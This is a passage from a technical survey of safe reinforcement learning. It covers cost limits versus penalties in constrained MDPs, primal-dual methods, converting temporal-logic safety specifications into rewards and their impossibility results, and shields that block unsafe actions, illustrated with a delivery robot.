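| 0.001 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.03 | 100% | 30 | 67% | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0 | 40% | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0 | 10% | 20 |

With the limit, the designer knows the maximum collision rate in advance, whatever q is. With the penalty, the rate can reach almost 40 per 1,000, which is within the bound on violations for optimal agents. But the robot with the limit collides as often as it is allowed to, even at q = 0.2, where each collision gains it only 10 units of reward, compared with 40 at q = 0.05. The penalty is better if the designer knows how much harm a collision does, and the limit is better if she knows what collision rate she can tolerate, though she can also use both.

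A limit on an expected total allows bad runs if good runs offset them. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right, and two rewards. The agent has to maximise the first reward while keeping the average of the second at 0 or above, and only the first step counts. If it starts on the right, it stays there and earns 1 on each reward. If it starts on the left, it can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second.

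If half the runs start on the left, the agent can always move right, because the other half make up for it. If 80% start on the left, it can move right in only a quarter of those runs, since 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0. The first reward then averages 0.4, twice what the best permissible deterministic policy earns. The best action in a state therefore depends partly on how often the agent starts somewhere else, whereas in an ordinary MDP it depends only on what can happen from that state on.

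### Why no fixed penalty gives the same policy

The delivery robot's best policy under the limit takes the short route on 40% of deliveries. With a penalty of λ per collision and no limit, its value is

8 + 2p − 0.05λp.

The value is highest at p = 1 when λ is below 40 and at p = 0 when λ is above 40. When λ is exactly 40, the value is 8 for every p, so all the policies are optimal, including both the one the designer wants and the one that always takes the short route, which exceeds the limit by a factor of two and a half.

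The number 40 is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, the rate at which reward and collisions trade off at the solution. Computing the multiplier, adding the weighted cost to the reward and solving the resulting ordinary MDP is not enough to solve the constrained problem. Szepesvári calls the belief that it is enough the scalarisation fallacy. Every ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so if this method were enough, some deterministic policy would always be optimal under the constraint too. The two-state example is a counterexample.

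He compares the situation to rock, paper, scissors. If Bob plays each move with equal probability, Alice wins and loses equally often whatever she does. She should still do the same, because otherwise Bob could change his strategy and beat her. Similarly, the constrained policy has to be one that no change in the multiplier could exploit. A fixed multiplier can't enforce this, because it never changes.

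Massiani and colleagues find the same tie in their own small example and conclude that penalties alone are unsuitable when the designer allows some risk. A limit of zero, by contrast, rules out every run that fails. This amounts to removing the unsafe actions from the environment, which leaves an ordinary MDP with a deterministic optimal policy. A large penalty can therefore replace a limit of zero, at least under their assumptions, but not a limit of 0.02.

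The problem also arises outside safety. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two options by coin toss at every step is optimal, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. Suppose the agent instead receives a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a fixed weight for each step in a region. If both weights are below 1, the best policy spends half the time at the base. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the best policy is to stay in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy is equally good.

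Two changes to the set-up remove the need for a tie or a coin. One adds the usual bonus for unpredictable behaviour. If the delivery robot receives a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy (a standard measure of randomness) of its choice, each penalty has exactly one best policy. A penalty of 40.8 then makes the robot take the short route 40% of the time. The designer still has to set the penalty precisely, because the robot takes that route 73% of the time at a penalty of 38 and 27% at 42.

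The other change is to make the state continuous. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) shows that deterministic policies can do as well as randomised ones if every individual state has probability zero. For example, if the robot starts at a random point along a loading bay, it can take the short route from 40% of the points and the long route from the rest.

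Randomised policies can be hard to defend. Szepesvári points out that when a policy chooses at random what a customer sees or how a car drives, it is difficult to explain the decision or hold anyone accountable. In a finite environment, insisting on a deterministic policy may sacrifice a lot of value, and even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard. However, with n constraints, there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states.

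### Are constrained preferences coherent?

Under the limit of 0.02, the designer prefers the long route to the short one because the short one breaks the limit. But she also prefers a mixture of 40% short and 60% long to the long route alone, because the mixture stays within the limit and is worth 8.8 instead of 8. These preferences violate independence, one of the conditions for expressing preferences through expected reward. If long is better than short, replacing 40% of the long routes with short ones should make things worse.

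Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case and another in which continuity fails. Continuity also fails in the delivery example, because it would require some gamble between the 40% mixture and the short route to be exactly as good as the long route. The mixture alone is better than the long route, but any gamble that adds a chance of the short route exceeds the limit and is worse.

Szepesvári sees the failure of scalarisation as evidence against the reward hypothesis, which he finds too narrow for problems with limits of this kind. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) offers a partial defence of reward. It studies a wider class of problems, including constrained MDPs, that no fixed reward function can express, and recasts them as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward. An ordinary reward-maximising algorithm can then choose the policy.

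Bowling and colleagues draw the opposite lesson, that constrained MDPs don't always fit their notion of a goal. Applied to the robot, their argument is that if a collision is so bad that a 5% risk is unacceptable, it's odd to accept that risk on four deliveries out of ten. If a collision is less serious than that, the designer should work out a penalty for it and subtract that from the reward.

The second reading is persuasive when the limit is only a stand-in for a penalty that the designer hasn't worked out. It is less persuasive when the limit comes from outside, for example because a city licenses the company for at most 20 collisions per 1,000 deliveries. The company then has to stay within the limit, but may have no opinion about how bad a single collision is. Limiting the expected number of collisions violates independence, but such a licence normally limits the actual number, and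 a preference about actual numbers can satisfy independence if the history covers the whole period and the agent can keep count.

### Learning to stay within a limit

When the environment is unknown, the usual approach is to learn the policy and the multipliers together. For costs C₁, …, Cₖ with limits d₁, …, dₖ, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σ λᵢ (Jᵢ(π) − dᵢ),

where Jᵢ(π) is the policy's expected total of cost i. The agent tries to make L large by changing π, and the algorithm tries to make it small by changing the multipliers, none of which may fall below zero. A primal-dual method alternates between two steps.

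1. Improve the policy with any ordinary learning algorithm, using the reward R − Σ λᵢCᵢ.
2. Replace each λᵢ by λᵢ + η(Jᵢ(π) − dᵢ), or by 0 if that is negative, where η is a small step size.

A multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it, so the designer doesn't have to search for the right penalty. But the delivery robot's two routes still tie when the multiplier is 40, and as it passes that value, the best policy jumps from always taking the short route to never taking it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that, in general, stopping such a method at some step doesn't guarantee that the current policy is close to optimal. The policies satisfy the constraints on average over training, but each of them may be far off.

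Szepesvári argues that the relative speed of the two steps is decisive, and that the multipliers should adapt quickly and the policy slowly. Almost all the papers he knows of do the reverse. He simulated a problem with two actions in which the right answer was to take each half the time. The method settled on that answer when the policy adapted slowly, though it took a long time and oscillated on the way, but when the multiplier adapted slowly, the policy kept swinging between the two actions. He says he has not seen a complete proof that the slow-policy version works.

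Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the switching. They treat the multipliers as part of the state and train one policy to act on any value of them. The agent continues to update the multipliers after deployment. For the delivery robot, each delivery would add η × (number of collisions − 0.02) to λ. While λ is below 40, the robot takes the short route and λ rises by 0.03η per delivery on average. While λ is above 40, it takes the long route and λ falls by 0.02η per delivery. These changes balance when the robot takes the short route on 40% of deliveries, so it reaches the right mixture without choosing routes at random.

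The multiplier keeps a running record of how far the robot has exceeded its limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, a run's long-term average cost stays within the limits, and that the expected reward per step is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds how far any single step can be from a limit. The proof requires that some policy meets all the limits with a margin and that the agent can estimate its costs without bias. In a simulation where the agent had to visit four regions at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, all 100 runs met the requirements over 200,000 steps.

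In 2017, Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation, which belongs to a different family of methods. Roy and colleagues describe these methods as first changing the policy to raise the reward, then projecting it back to one that satisfies the constraints. The aim is to stay within the limits throughout training, whereas a Lagrangian method may break them until the multipliers have grown. Massiani and colleagues note that such methods typically restrict exploration and may produce a policy that is safe but not the best available.

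### What the experiments found

Roy and colleagues compared penalties chosen by hand with learned multipliers in a video-game arena. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy up 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps on every combination.

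| Requirements enforced | Combinations of weights tried | Combinations that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The agent ignored the requirements when the weights were low and neglected the goal when they were high. The last row doesn't prove that no good combination exists, since a finer grid or longer training might have found one. But the search required a lot of computation, with over a billion steps across the 343 runs.

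For the constrained version, Roy and colleagues used costs that are 1 whenever an unwanted behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is the share of time the agent spends on that behaviour, so a designer who wants the agent in lava at most 1% of the time sets the limit to 0.01. With arbitrary cost functions, the designer may have no idea what limit is sensible. In one earlier study, the researchers had to train an unconstrained agent first to find a suitable limit.

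When Roy and colleagues imposed five requirements one at a time, the method met each of them. When they imposed all five together, the agent met them but failed completely at the main task. It had settled into a trivial behaviour that satisfied the constraints, and it couldn't reach a better one without breaking them along the way. Roy and colleagues then added a sixth constraint, that the agent must reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and the agent learned to do the task within the limits. It learned much faster when the new constraint's multiplier also increased the weight of the main reward, which gives feedback on progress at every step.

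Multipliers also caused problems. In one test, researchers required the agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, kept this constraint in place for 7.5 million steps, and then replaced it with a feasible one. The multiplier grew without limit and the agent's performance collapsed. Scaling the multipliers and the weight of the main reward so that they always add up to 1 prevented this.

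Each run with all the constraints took 10 million steps, over three times as many as a run in the grid search, so the comparison isn't entirely even. But five such runs take 50 million steps, a twentieth of what the unsuccessful search needed. The agent also observed how often it had shown each behaviour so far in the episode, which gave it some of the memory that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues recommend. The approach also worked on a much larger map with buildings, tunnels and 50 jump-pads, where an agent trained for up to 50 million steps met four constraints and still reached its goals.

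Penalties have outperformed explicit constraints in tests where the aim is to avoid failure altogether. *ROSARL* used a task from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments, in which a robot has to reach a goal without touching any hazards. It changed the task so that a collision ended the episode, and compared its learned penalty with constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian method, both with a cost limit of zero. It reports that agents with the learned penalty completed tasks while avoiding unsafe states, but the constrained methods often broke the limit. Massiani and colleagues cite an earlier Safety Gym benchmark in which penalty methods also outperformed constrained policy optimisation. These results fit the theory, since a limit of zero is the case in which a large enough penalty can replace a constraint.

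Researchers have since applied constrained training beyond small simulated robots. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) cites versions for language models that learn from human feedback and for robots that act on images and instructions.

### An average limit and a single run

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over many runs. With 0.02 expected collisions per delivery, the robot has one collision in 50 deliveries on average. If deliveries are independent, there is a 36% chance that a batch of 50 has no collisions and an 8% chance that it has three or more. The limit would also permit a fleet in which 60% of the robots always take the long route and 40% always take the short one. Customers served by the short-route robots would face a 5% risk of collision on every delivery.

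The limit also doesn't distinguish between many small violations and a few large ones. An agent that may spend 1% of its time in lava could step into it briefly in every episode or spend one whole episode in a hundred there. If the total cost can't be negative, the probability that it reaches k in a given run is at most d/k, so a low limit makes extreme runs rare without ruling them out. A designer who worries about them can instead assign a cost of 1 to any run that contains a collision, however many there are, so that the limit applies directly to the probability of such a run.

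The guarantee of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues holds for individual runs, but only over the long term. A delivery robot that starts with λ = 0 and a step size of 1 takes the short route for about 1,300 deliveries before λ reaches 40. By then it has had about 65 collisions, against a limit of 26. A larger step size would shorten this phase but weaken the guarantee on reward.

A constraint requires every run to comply only if its limit is zero, and no amount of testing can confirm that a robot meets that limit. After 1,000 deliveries without a collision, the true collision rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.003 per delivery. A designer who needs every run to comply must either know enough about the environment to prove that it will, or check each action before the robot carries it out, as a shield does.

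## Can a safety requirement written in logic be turned into a reward?

A designer can write the requirement that an agent never collide as a logical formula. But most learning algorithms work only with rewards, so researchers have looked for ways to convert a formula into rewards that lead an agent to satisfy it.

### Requirements as formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements on sequences. It starts with statements that are true or false at each step, such as "collision", "delivered" and "charging". It combines them with "and", "or", "not" and operators that refer to time. Three formulas for the delivery robot are:

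- □¬collision, or "always no collision": the robot never collides.
- ◇delivered, or "eventually delivered": the robot delivers the parcel at some point.
- □◇charging, or "always eventually charging": at every step there is still a visit to the charger to come, so the robot recharges infinitely often.

The operator "until" (U) links two statements. For example, ¬collision U delivered means that the robot delivers the parcel and does not collide before then.

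LTL formulas describe runs that never end. The ban on collisions is a safety property, because a run that breaks it does so at a particular step and nothing later can undo the violation. The other two formulas in the list are liveness properties, which require something good to happen. No finite stretch of behaviour can break them, since a robot that hasn't delivered its parcel after a million steps may still deliver it.

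Chance affects which run occurs, so a policy's value under a formula is its satisfaction probability, the probability that its run satisfies the formula. This can be a very strict standard. A robot that makes deliveries forever and always takes the short route, with a 5% chance of collision per delivery, is certain to collide eventually. Its satisfaction probability for "never collide" is therefore 0, and it would still be 0 if the chance per delivery were one in a million.

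The formula is made of statements that are true or false, but the states of an MDP may be coordinates and speeds. A labelling function connects the two by listing which statements are true in each state. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a grid map of an office, where the labels mark the coffee machine, the room where the coffee must be delivered and the decorations that the robot must not step on. The designer has to supply this function, and any check of the formula can only be as accurate as the labels. If the delivery robot's bump sensor misses light contact, a run with a light collision counts as safe.

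### From a formula to a reward

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to convert a specification such as ¬collision U delivered (no collision until delivery) into a reward.

1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels one step at a time. This one needs three states: "under way", "delivered" and "failed".
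2. Form the product of the automaton and the MDP. Each state of the product is a pair, consisting of a state of the MDP and a state of the automaton. The MDP part changes with its usual probabilities, and the labels determine how the automaton part changes.
3. Attach rewards to the transitions that count as success. Here the agent earns 1 for moving from "under way" to "delivered" and 0 otherwise.
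4. Run an ordinary learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, on the product. This doesn't require the transition probabilities, because the algorithm can take a step in the real environment or a simulator and then update the automaton.

The automaton gives the reward a memory, which can help as it did in the XOR task. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, give an example in which an agent should reach a goal without ever entering a bad state. Action 1 leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action 2 leads safely to the goal with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent gets stuck in a bad state forever. Only action 2 has any chance of success. Suppose γ is 0.8, the goal earns 1, and each step in a bad state costs r. Then action 2 has the higher value only if

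r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

For p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 works. For p = 0.3, the left-hand side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works. The agent is penalised once if it takes action 1 but repeatedly if it gets stuck, and a larger penalty makes this worse. In the product, the agent earns 1 only if it reaches the goal without having entered a bad state. Action 1 is worth 0 and action 2 is worth 0.64(1 − p), which ranks them correctly for every p below 1.

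Toro Icarte and colleagues developed this idea into the reward machine, an automaton whose current state determines which reward function applies. In their coffee task, the machine changes state when the robot picks up the coffee, and the robot earns a reward for reaching the office only after that. Stepping on a decoration ends the run with no reward. A reward machine with one state is an ordinary Markov reward function. With more states, the reward can depend on the past, but the machine can distinguish only a finite number of cases, so it can't keep an unlimited count of the robot's visits to a place, for example.

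### Why discounted rewards are not enough

A conversion preserves optimality if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the requirement. Alur and colleagues require this to hold for all transition probabilities, because the conversion can't depend on probabilities the learning agent doesn't know. They prove that no discounted reward does this for reachability, the requirement to eventually reach some target.

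Their counterexample can be illustrated with the delivery robot. The robot can cross a bridge, which gets it to the customer at once but may leave it stranded for good, or it can wait at a barrier that has a small chance of opening at each step, after which it delivers the parcel. Waiting satisfies the requirement with probability 1, however small that chance is, so it is better than crossing the bridge.

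Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 on delivery, the bridge works with probability 0.9, and the barrier opens with probability 0.01 per step. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted reward is 0.81 for taking the bridge and only 0.07 for waiting. Raising γ to 0.999 changes these values to 0.899 and 0.908, which puts them in the correct order, but a slower barrier would reverse it again.

The proof shows that no cleverer choice of rewards can help.

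1. Suppose some discounted reward preserves optimality. If the barrier never opens and the bridge never fails, only the bridge gets the parcel delivered, so the bridge must have the higher value, by some margin.
2. Now let the barrier open extremely rarely and give the bridge a tiny chance of failure. Discounting makes the distant future almost irrelevant, so both values change by less than the margin allows.
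3. The bridge therefore still has the higher value, although waiting is now certain to succeed and the bridge is not.

This argument also applies to rewards that depend on the entire history, so extra memory does not help here. A similar proof works for safety properties.

The limit average, the long-run average reward per step, avoids the problem. For reachability, a reward machine gives 0 at each step before the delivery and 1 at each step afterwards. The average tends to 1 if the robot ever delivers and is 0 if it never does, so its expected value equals the probability of satisfying the requirement. For safety, the machine gives 1 per step until the first collision and 0 from then on. The drawback is that the limit average does not favour early delivery, since a delivery after a thousand years produces the same average as a delivery today.

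"Recharge infinitely often" is harder to turn into a reward. Giving a reward of 1 for every step at the charger can favour a robot that might violate the formula over one that is certain to satisfy it. A robot that charges on half of its steps, but has a 10% chance of breaking down before it starts, receives an average of 0.45 per step. A robot that charges on every tenth step and never breaks down receives only 0.1.

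Alur and colleagues prove that this attempt can't be repaired with any abstract reward machine, which receives only the labels and could therefore be used in any environment. A machine has finitely many states, so during a long stretch without charging it must eventually enter a loop. Lengthening these stretches brings the average reward arbitrarily close to the loop's average. The loop's average must be lower, by a fixed margin, than the average for charging at every step, or the machine wouldn't reward charging more than not charging. A policy that charges constantly with probability just below 1 therefore earns more than one that keeps charging forever but does so rarely.

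Some conversions work for all LTL formulas, but only with a suitable parameter. In a method that Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues published in 2019, each visit to an accepting state ends the run successfully with probability 1 − λ, and the agent maximises its chance of such an ending. Suppose one policy visits the charger exactly 20 times and then breaks down, while another keeps visiting it forever with probability 0.8 and otherwise never gets there. With λ = 0.9, the first policy succeeds with probability 0.88 and wrongly ranks above the second. With λ = 0.99, its probability falls to 0.18 and it ranks below the second, as it should. How large λ has to be depends on how many visits a policy can make before it fails, and therefore on the transition probabilities, which are unknown. Another method uses two discount factors and has the same weakness. In practice, designers choose a large default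 value, which may not be large enough.

### "Never" and "almost never"

Part of the trouble with safety properties comes from the properties themselves, whichever conversion is chosen. Alur and colleagues call a specification robust if small errors in the transition probabilities lead only to small losses. More exactly, for every ε there is a δ such that a policy that is optimal in a model whose probabilities are off by at most δ is ε-optimal in the real environment. Discounted rewards are robust in this sense, but a three-state example shows that safety properties are not.

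Suppose the robot is in a parking bay. At each step it can stay or cross a busy road to a fenced yard, where it would be safe forever. In the real environment, staying is always safe and crossing always ends in a collision. The robot should therefore stay, which gives it a satisfaction probability of 1.

Now suppose the model is slightly wrong and gives each of these outcomes probability 1 − δ instead of 1, where δ is one in a million. In this model, a robot that stays forever is certain to be hit eventually, so its satisfaction probability is 0. A robot that crosses at once has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the yard. Every optimal policy in the model therefore crosses the road, but in the real environment crossing has a satisfaction probability of 0. The same happens for any positive δ, however small.

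A discounted penalty does not cause this reversal. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for a collision, staying has an expected discounted penalty of about 0.00001 in the faulty model, while crossing has one of almost 1, so the robot stays. A tiny risk at every step becomes as bad as certain disaster only over an endless, undiscounted future.

Call a conversion from safety to discounted rewards robust if every near-optimal policy for the reward is also near-optimal for the formula. It follows that no such conversion can be robust. This holds even if the conversion may change the states and actions, as the product construction does, provided that each new step uses at most one step of the original environment. The conversion can't depend on the probabilities, so it treats the real parking bay and the faulty model in the same way, and the two converted problems differ by at most δ. Discounted rewards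 are robust to such small differences, so an optimal policy for one converted problem is near-optimal for the other. If the conversion were robust, crossing the road would therefore be near-optimal for the formula in the real environment, which it is not.

The other consequence is that no learning algorithm for safety properties can be probably approximately correct (PAC), as Alur and colleagues prove, although PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards. An algorithm is PAC if, with high probability, at most N of the policies it produces fall short of the optimum by more than ε. N may depend on the size of the problem, on ε and on the required confidence, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

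Suppose the robot can stay in the left bay or move permanently to the right one. In environment A, the left bay has no collision risk and the right one has a risk of δ per step. In environment B, the risks are swapped. No policy is near-optimal in both, so each of the first 2N + 1 policies that the algorithm produces is bad in A or in B, and at least one environment has more than N bad policies. But if δ is small enough, the robot will probably see no collisions while the algorithm produces these policies, so its observations will be the same in both environments. The algorithm therefore can't satisfy the PAC guarantee in both. Even if N is a million, a risk of one in 20 million per step is low enough for the proof to work at 90% confidence.

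The same holds for reachability and for limit-average rewards, which can encode safety, so the obstacle is not limited to logic. In concurrent work, Yang, Littman and Carbin found that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm exactly when its truth is settled within a fixed number of steps, as with "no collision in the first 1,000 steps".

### Open problems and later answers

Alur and colleagues left four open problems. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, solved two of them.

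They proved that every LTL formula has an optimality-preserving conversion to a limit-average reward machine. This is consistent with the impossibility proof for abstract machines because their machine receives the environment's states and actions as well as the labels. It records every transition the agent has made and uses them to find loops on which the agent could satisfy the formula forever. While the agent follows such a loop, it earns 1 at every step, not only when it reaches the charger, so how often it charges no longer affects the reward. If it leaves the loop, it earns nothing until it discovers a new transition. A policy that is ε-optimal for this reward is also ε-optimal for the formula. The number of machine states can grow exponentially, but if the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing how likely they are, a machine about as small as the automaton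 is enough.

Le and colleagues also showed that an agent can learn optimal policies for LTL formulas in the limit. The agent solves a series of discounted problems in which the discount factor γ approaches 1 and the permitted error approaches 0. The chance of failure in round k is at most 1/k², and these chances have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail.

Their reward machine preserves optimality for all LTL formulas without using the transition probabilities, at least for average rewards. This answers a third question from Alur and colleagues, who had asked whether a conversion could do this if it was allowed to alter the environment. The reward machine does it without altering the environment. It is still unknown whether a robust conversion to discounted rewards exists if each step in the new environment may use any number of steps in the original one. Alur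 and colleagues point out that even if one exists, simulating a single step might take arbitrarily long.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns without converting the requirement into rewards. In round k, the algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, and it allows an error of at most 1/2ᵏ. The assumption becomes true after finitely many rounds. There are only finitely many deterministic policies that ignore the past, so once the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best and the second best, any policy within that error is optimal. With probability 1, the algorithm returns only optimal policies from some round onwards.

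On nine standard benchmarks, the policy's performance typically settled by round 2. In the benchmark described in detail, however, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the achievable probability began to converge only around round 16. An agent may therefore have the right policy long before anyone can confirm it. These results are compatible with the PAC impossibility proof because, in general, nobody can tell when the last mistake has happened.

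### Changing the requirement or adding knowledge

Littman and colleagues suggest relaxing the formula with their geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), in which each temporal operator has a fixed chance of expiring at every step. "Always no collision" then means the robot must not collide before the operator expires. If the operator lasts 1,000 steps on average, staying has a satisfaction probability of about 0.999 in the faulty model of the parking bay, while the probability for crossing is still one in a million, so the robot stays. Small errors in the model's probabilities again have small effects.

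One test of GLTL used a small grid where an agent had to reach a red cell without touching blue ones and then go to a green cell. The optimal policy went round a blue wall on the way to red, then straight through it to green, because the ban on touching blue ended once the agent reached red. A ban that can expire over time is also weaker. If it lasts 1,000 steps on average, it has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of still being in force after 10,000 steps, so later collisions hardly count. As with discounting, the designer has to decide how far ahead the agent should look.

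A designer who wants to keep the original formula can instead supply knowledge of the environment. If she knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least p, then the chance of missing a particular one in n trials is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, 688 uneventful trials of an action in some state reduce this chance to one in a thousand. Without a lower bound, no number of trials is enough. Palasamudram and colleagues list other kinds of knowledge that make PAC guarantees possible, including how quickly the process settles into its long-run behaviour and how far the agent can expect to be from its target. These quantities are usually unknown too, but a designer may be able to bound them if she knows, for example, that a sensor fails on average at least once in 10,000 readings.

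### Keeping the reward and the formula apart

The designer can also leave the task reward alone and put the formula in a separate component. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) call this component a "restraining bolt", after a *Star Wars* device that limits what droids can do. The bolt has its own sensors and checks formulas that the agent may be unable to evaluate. In one example, a robot serves guests at a party. The bolt requires exactly one drink and one snack for each person and no alcohol for minors, but the robot can't perceive anyone's age or remember who has had what.

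The bolt gives the robot the current state of the automaton for each formula, and extra reward when a formula is satisfied. De Giacomo and colleagues argue that the robot can then learn an optimal policy without access to the bolt's other information. Their proof assumes that this hidden information does not affect what happens next, given the robot's own observations and the automaton's state. At the party, the robot would need some other way to tell the guests apart, such as where they are standing.

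In the video game Breakout, two different agents learned with the same bolt to remove the columns of bricks from left to right. An agent that could shoot at the bricks trained for 5 minutes, and one that could only bounce the ball trained for an hour. Because the bolt is separate from the agent, a designer can write a rule once and use it with different agents. But the bolt influences an agent only by adding to its reward, so the agent conforms "as much as possible" and may still break the rule if the task reward is large enough. The designer has to scale the extra reward properly, which is the same problem as choosing a penalty.

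Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, give the formula strict priority over reward. They look for the policy with the highest discounted reward among those that satisfy the formula with probability 1. Their constraints are ω-regular, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise the infinite sequences that satisfy them. All LTL formulas are ω-regular.

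For a safety property, an optimal policy exists if at least one policy satisfies the property with certainty. For a liveness property, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose the delivery robot must eventually deliver its parcel, but earns 1 for each step it spends at the depot, with γ = 0.9. Waiting one more step before delivering always earns more, so the robot can get arbitrarily close to a value of 10, but reaching 10 would require waiting forever, which breaks the constraint.

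Zeitler and colleagues prove that if the constraint can be satisfied with certainty, then for every ε there is a policy within ε of the best possible value, and an algorithm can find one in polynomial time. One such policy maximises reward for a set number of steps, avoiding states from which the constraint can no longer be satisfied with certainty, and then switches to a policy that satisfies it. In the depot example, the robot can leave after 44 steps if ε is 0.1 but has to wait for 88 if ε is 0.001. Getting closer to the optimum therefore delays the delivery, so a designer who cares about delay has to include it in the reward or the formula.

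The algorithm needs a full description of the MDP. The constraint alone requires knowing only which transitions are possible, because whether a policy can satisfy a formula with certainty doesn't depend on the exact probabilities. Misestimating the probability of a transition known to be possible would therefore not affect the guarantee, but treating a one-in-a-million danger as impossible would invalidate it.

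For unknown environments, Zeitler and colleagues turn the constraint back into a reward by adding a penalty for breaking it that outweighs anything the agent could earn in an episode. They tested this on simulated aircraft that had to follow a leader, keep a safe distance and reach a target region. In the hardest task, two aircraft had to take turns in the region. The table gives the share of episodes in which the best policy from each method met all the requirements. The first three rows use PPO or soft actor-critic, another standard learning algorithm, and the last uses constrained policy optimisation.

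| Method | One aircraft | One aircraft with obstacles | Two aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, penalty for unsafe behaviour only | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| PPO, penalty for breaking any requirement | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Soft actor-critic, same penalty | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 100% | 0% | 12% |

The comparison slightly favours the penalties, because constrained policy optimisation was slower to run and trained on about a quarter as many steps, though it had stopped improving. Zeitler and colleagues also aim only for the final policy to meet the constraint, so the agent can still break it during training.

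## How does a shield enforce a safety specification?

A shield blocks or replaces a forbidden action before the agent carries it out, so unlike a penalty, it works even while the agent is still learning. Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for controllers that react continuously to their surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to learning agents.

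### Computing which actions are safe

The designer supplies a safety property, usually as an LTL formula, and a model of the part of the environment that matters for safety. Each state in the product of the model and the formula's automaton records whether a violation has occurred. An algorithm then works backwards from the states where one has.

1. Start with the set W of all states in which no violation has occurred.
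2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead out of W.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.
4. In each remaining state, allow exactly the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in W.

The final W is called the winning region because Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game. The agent chooses an action, an opponent chooses the worst possible outcome of that action, and the agent wins if it never violates the specification. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, the running time grows only linearly with the size of the model.

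Suppose the delivery robot moves between six cells, with A, B and C in the top row and D, E and F below them. F is a pit that the robot must never fall into. B and C are icy and slope towards the pit, so the robot can't turn back there and its brakes may fail.

| Cell | Actions and possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| A (depot) | right: B; down: D |
| B (ice) | right: C; brake: B or C |
| C (ice) | down: F; brake: C or F |
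| D | up: A; right: E |
| E (customer) | left: D; wait: E; right: F |
| F (pit) | violation |

At first, W contains every cell except F. In the first round, the algorithm removes C, because both actions there could end in the pit. In the second round, it removes B, because both actions there could lead to C. A stays in W because the robot can go down to D, and D and E also have safe actions. Nothing changes in the third round, so W consists of A, D and E. The shield blocks "right" at the depot and at the customer, and allows every other action in those three cells.

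A shield that checked only one step ahead would block only the actions that can lead directly into the pit. It would let the robot go from A to B and from B to C, where no safe action remains. Checking two steps ahead would not help at the depot either, because the pit is three steps away, and a longer slope would require checking even further ahead. The backward computation avoids this problem by continuing until the set stops changing.

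Alshiekh and colleagues' main example is a tank that holds up to 100 litres of water and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. The automaton needs six states to track the valve, and the model has 100 water levels, which gives 600 combinations. The game adds one state for failure and one for behaviour that the model excludes, for a total of 602.

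### Why both guarantees hold

If the model is correct and the start state is in W, a shield computed in this way guarantees that no run violates the specification. The run starts in W, every allowed action keeps it in W, and W contains no violations. The shield also guarantees that the agent always has a safe action, because the algorithm would have removed any state without one.

This proof requires no assumptions about the agent, so it holds from the first step of training and for any policy, including an optimal one, a half-trained one and one aimed at causing a collision. Goodall and colleagues describe every policy in the shielded MDP as absolutely safe.

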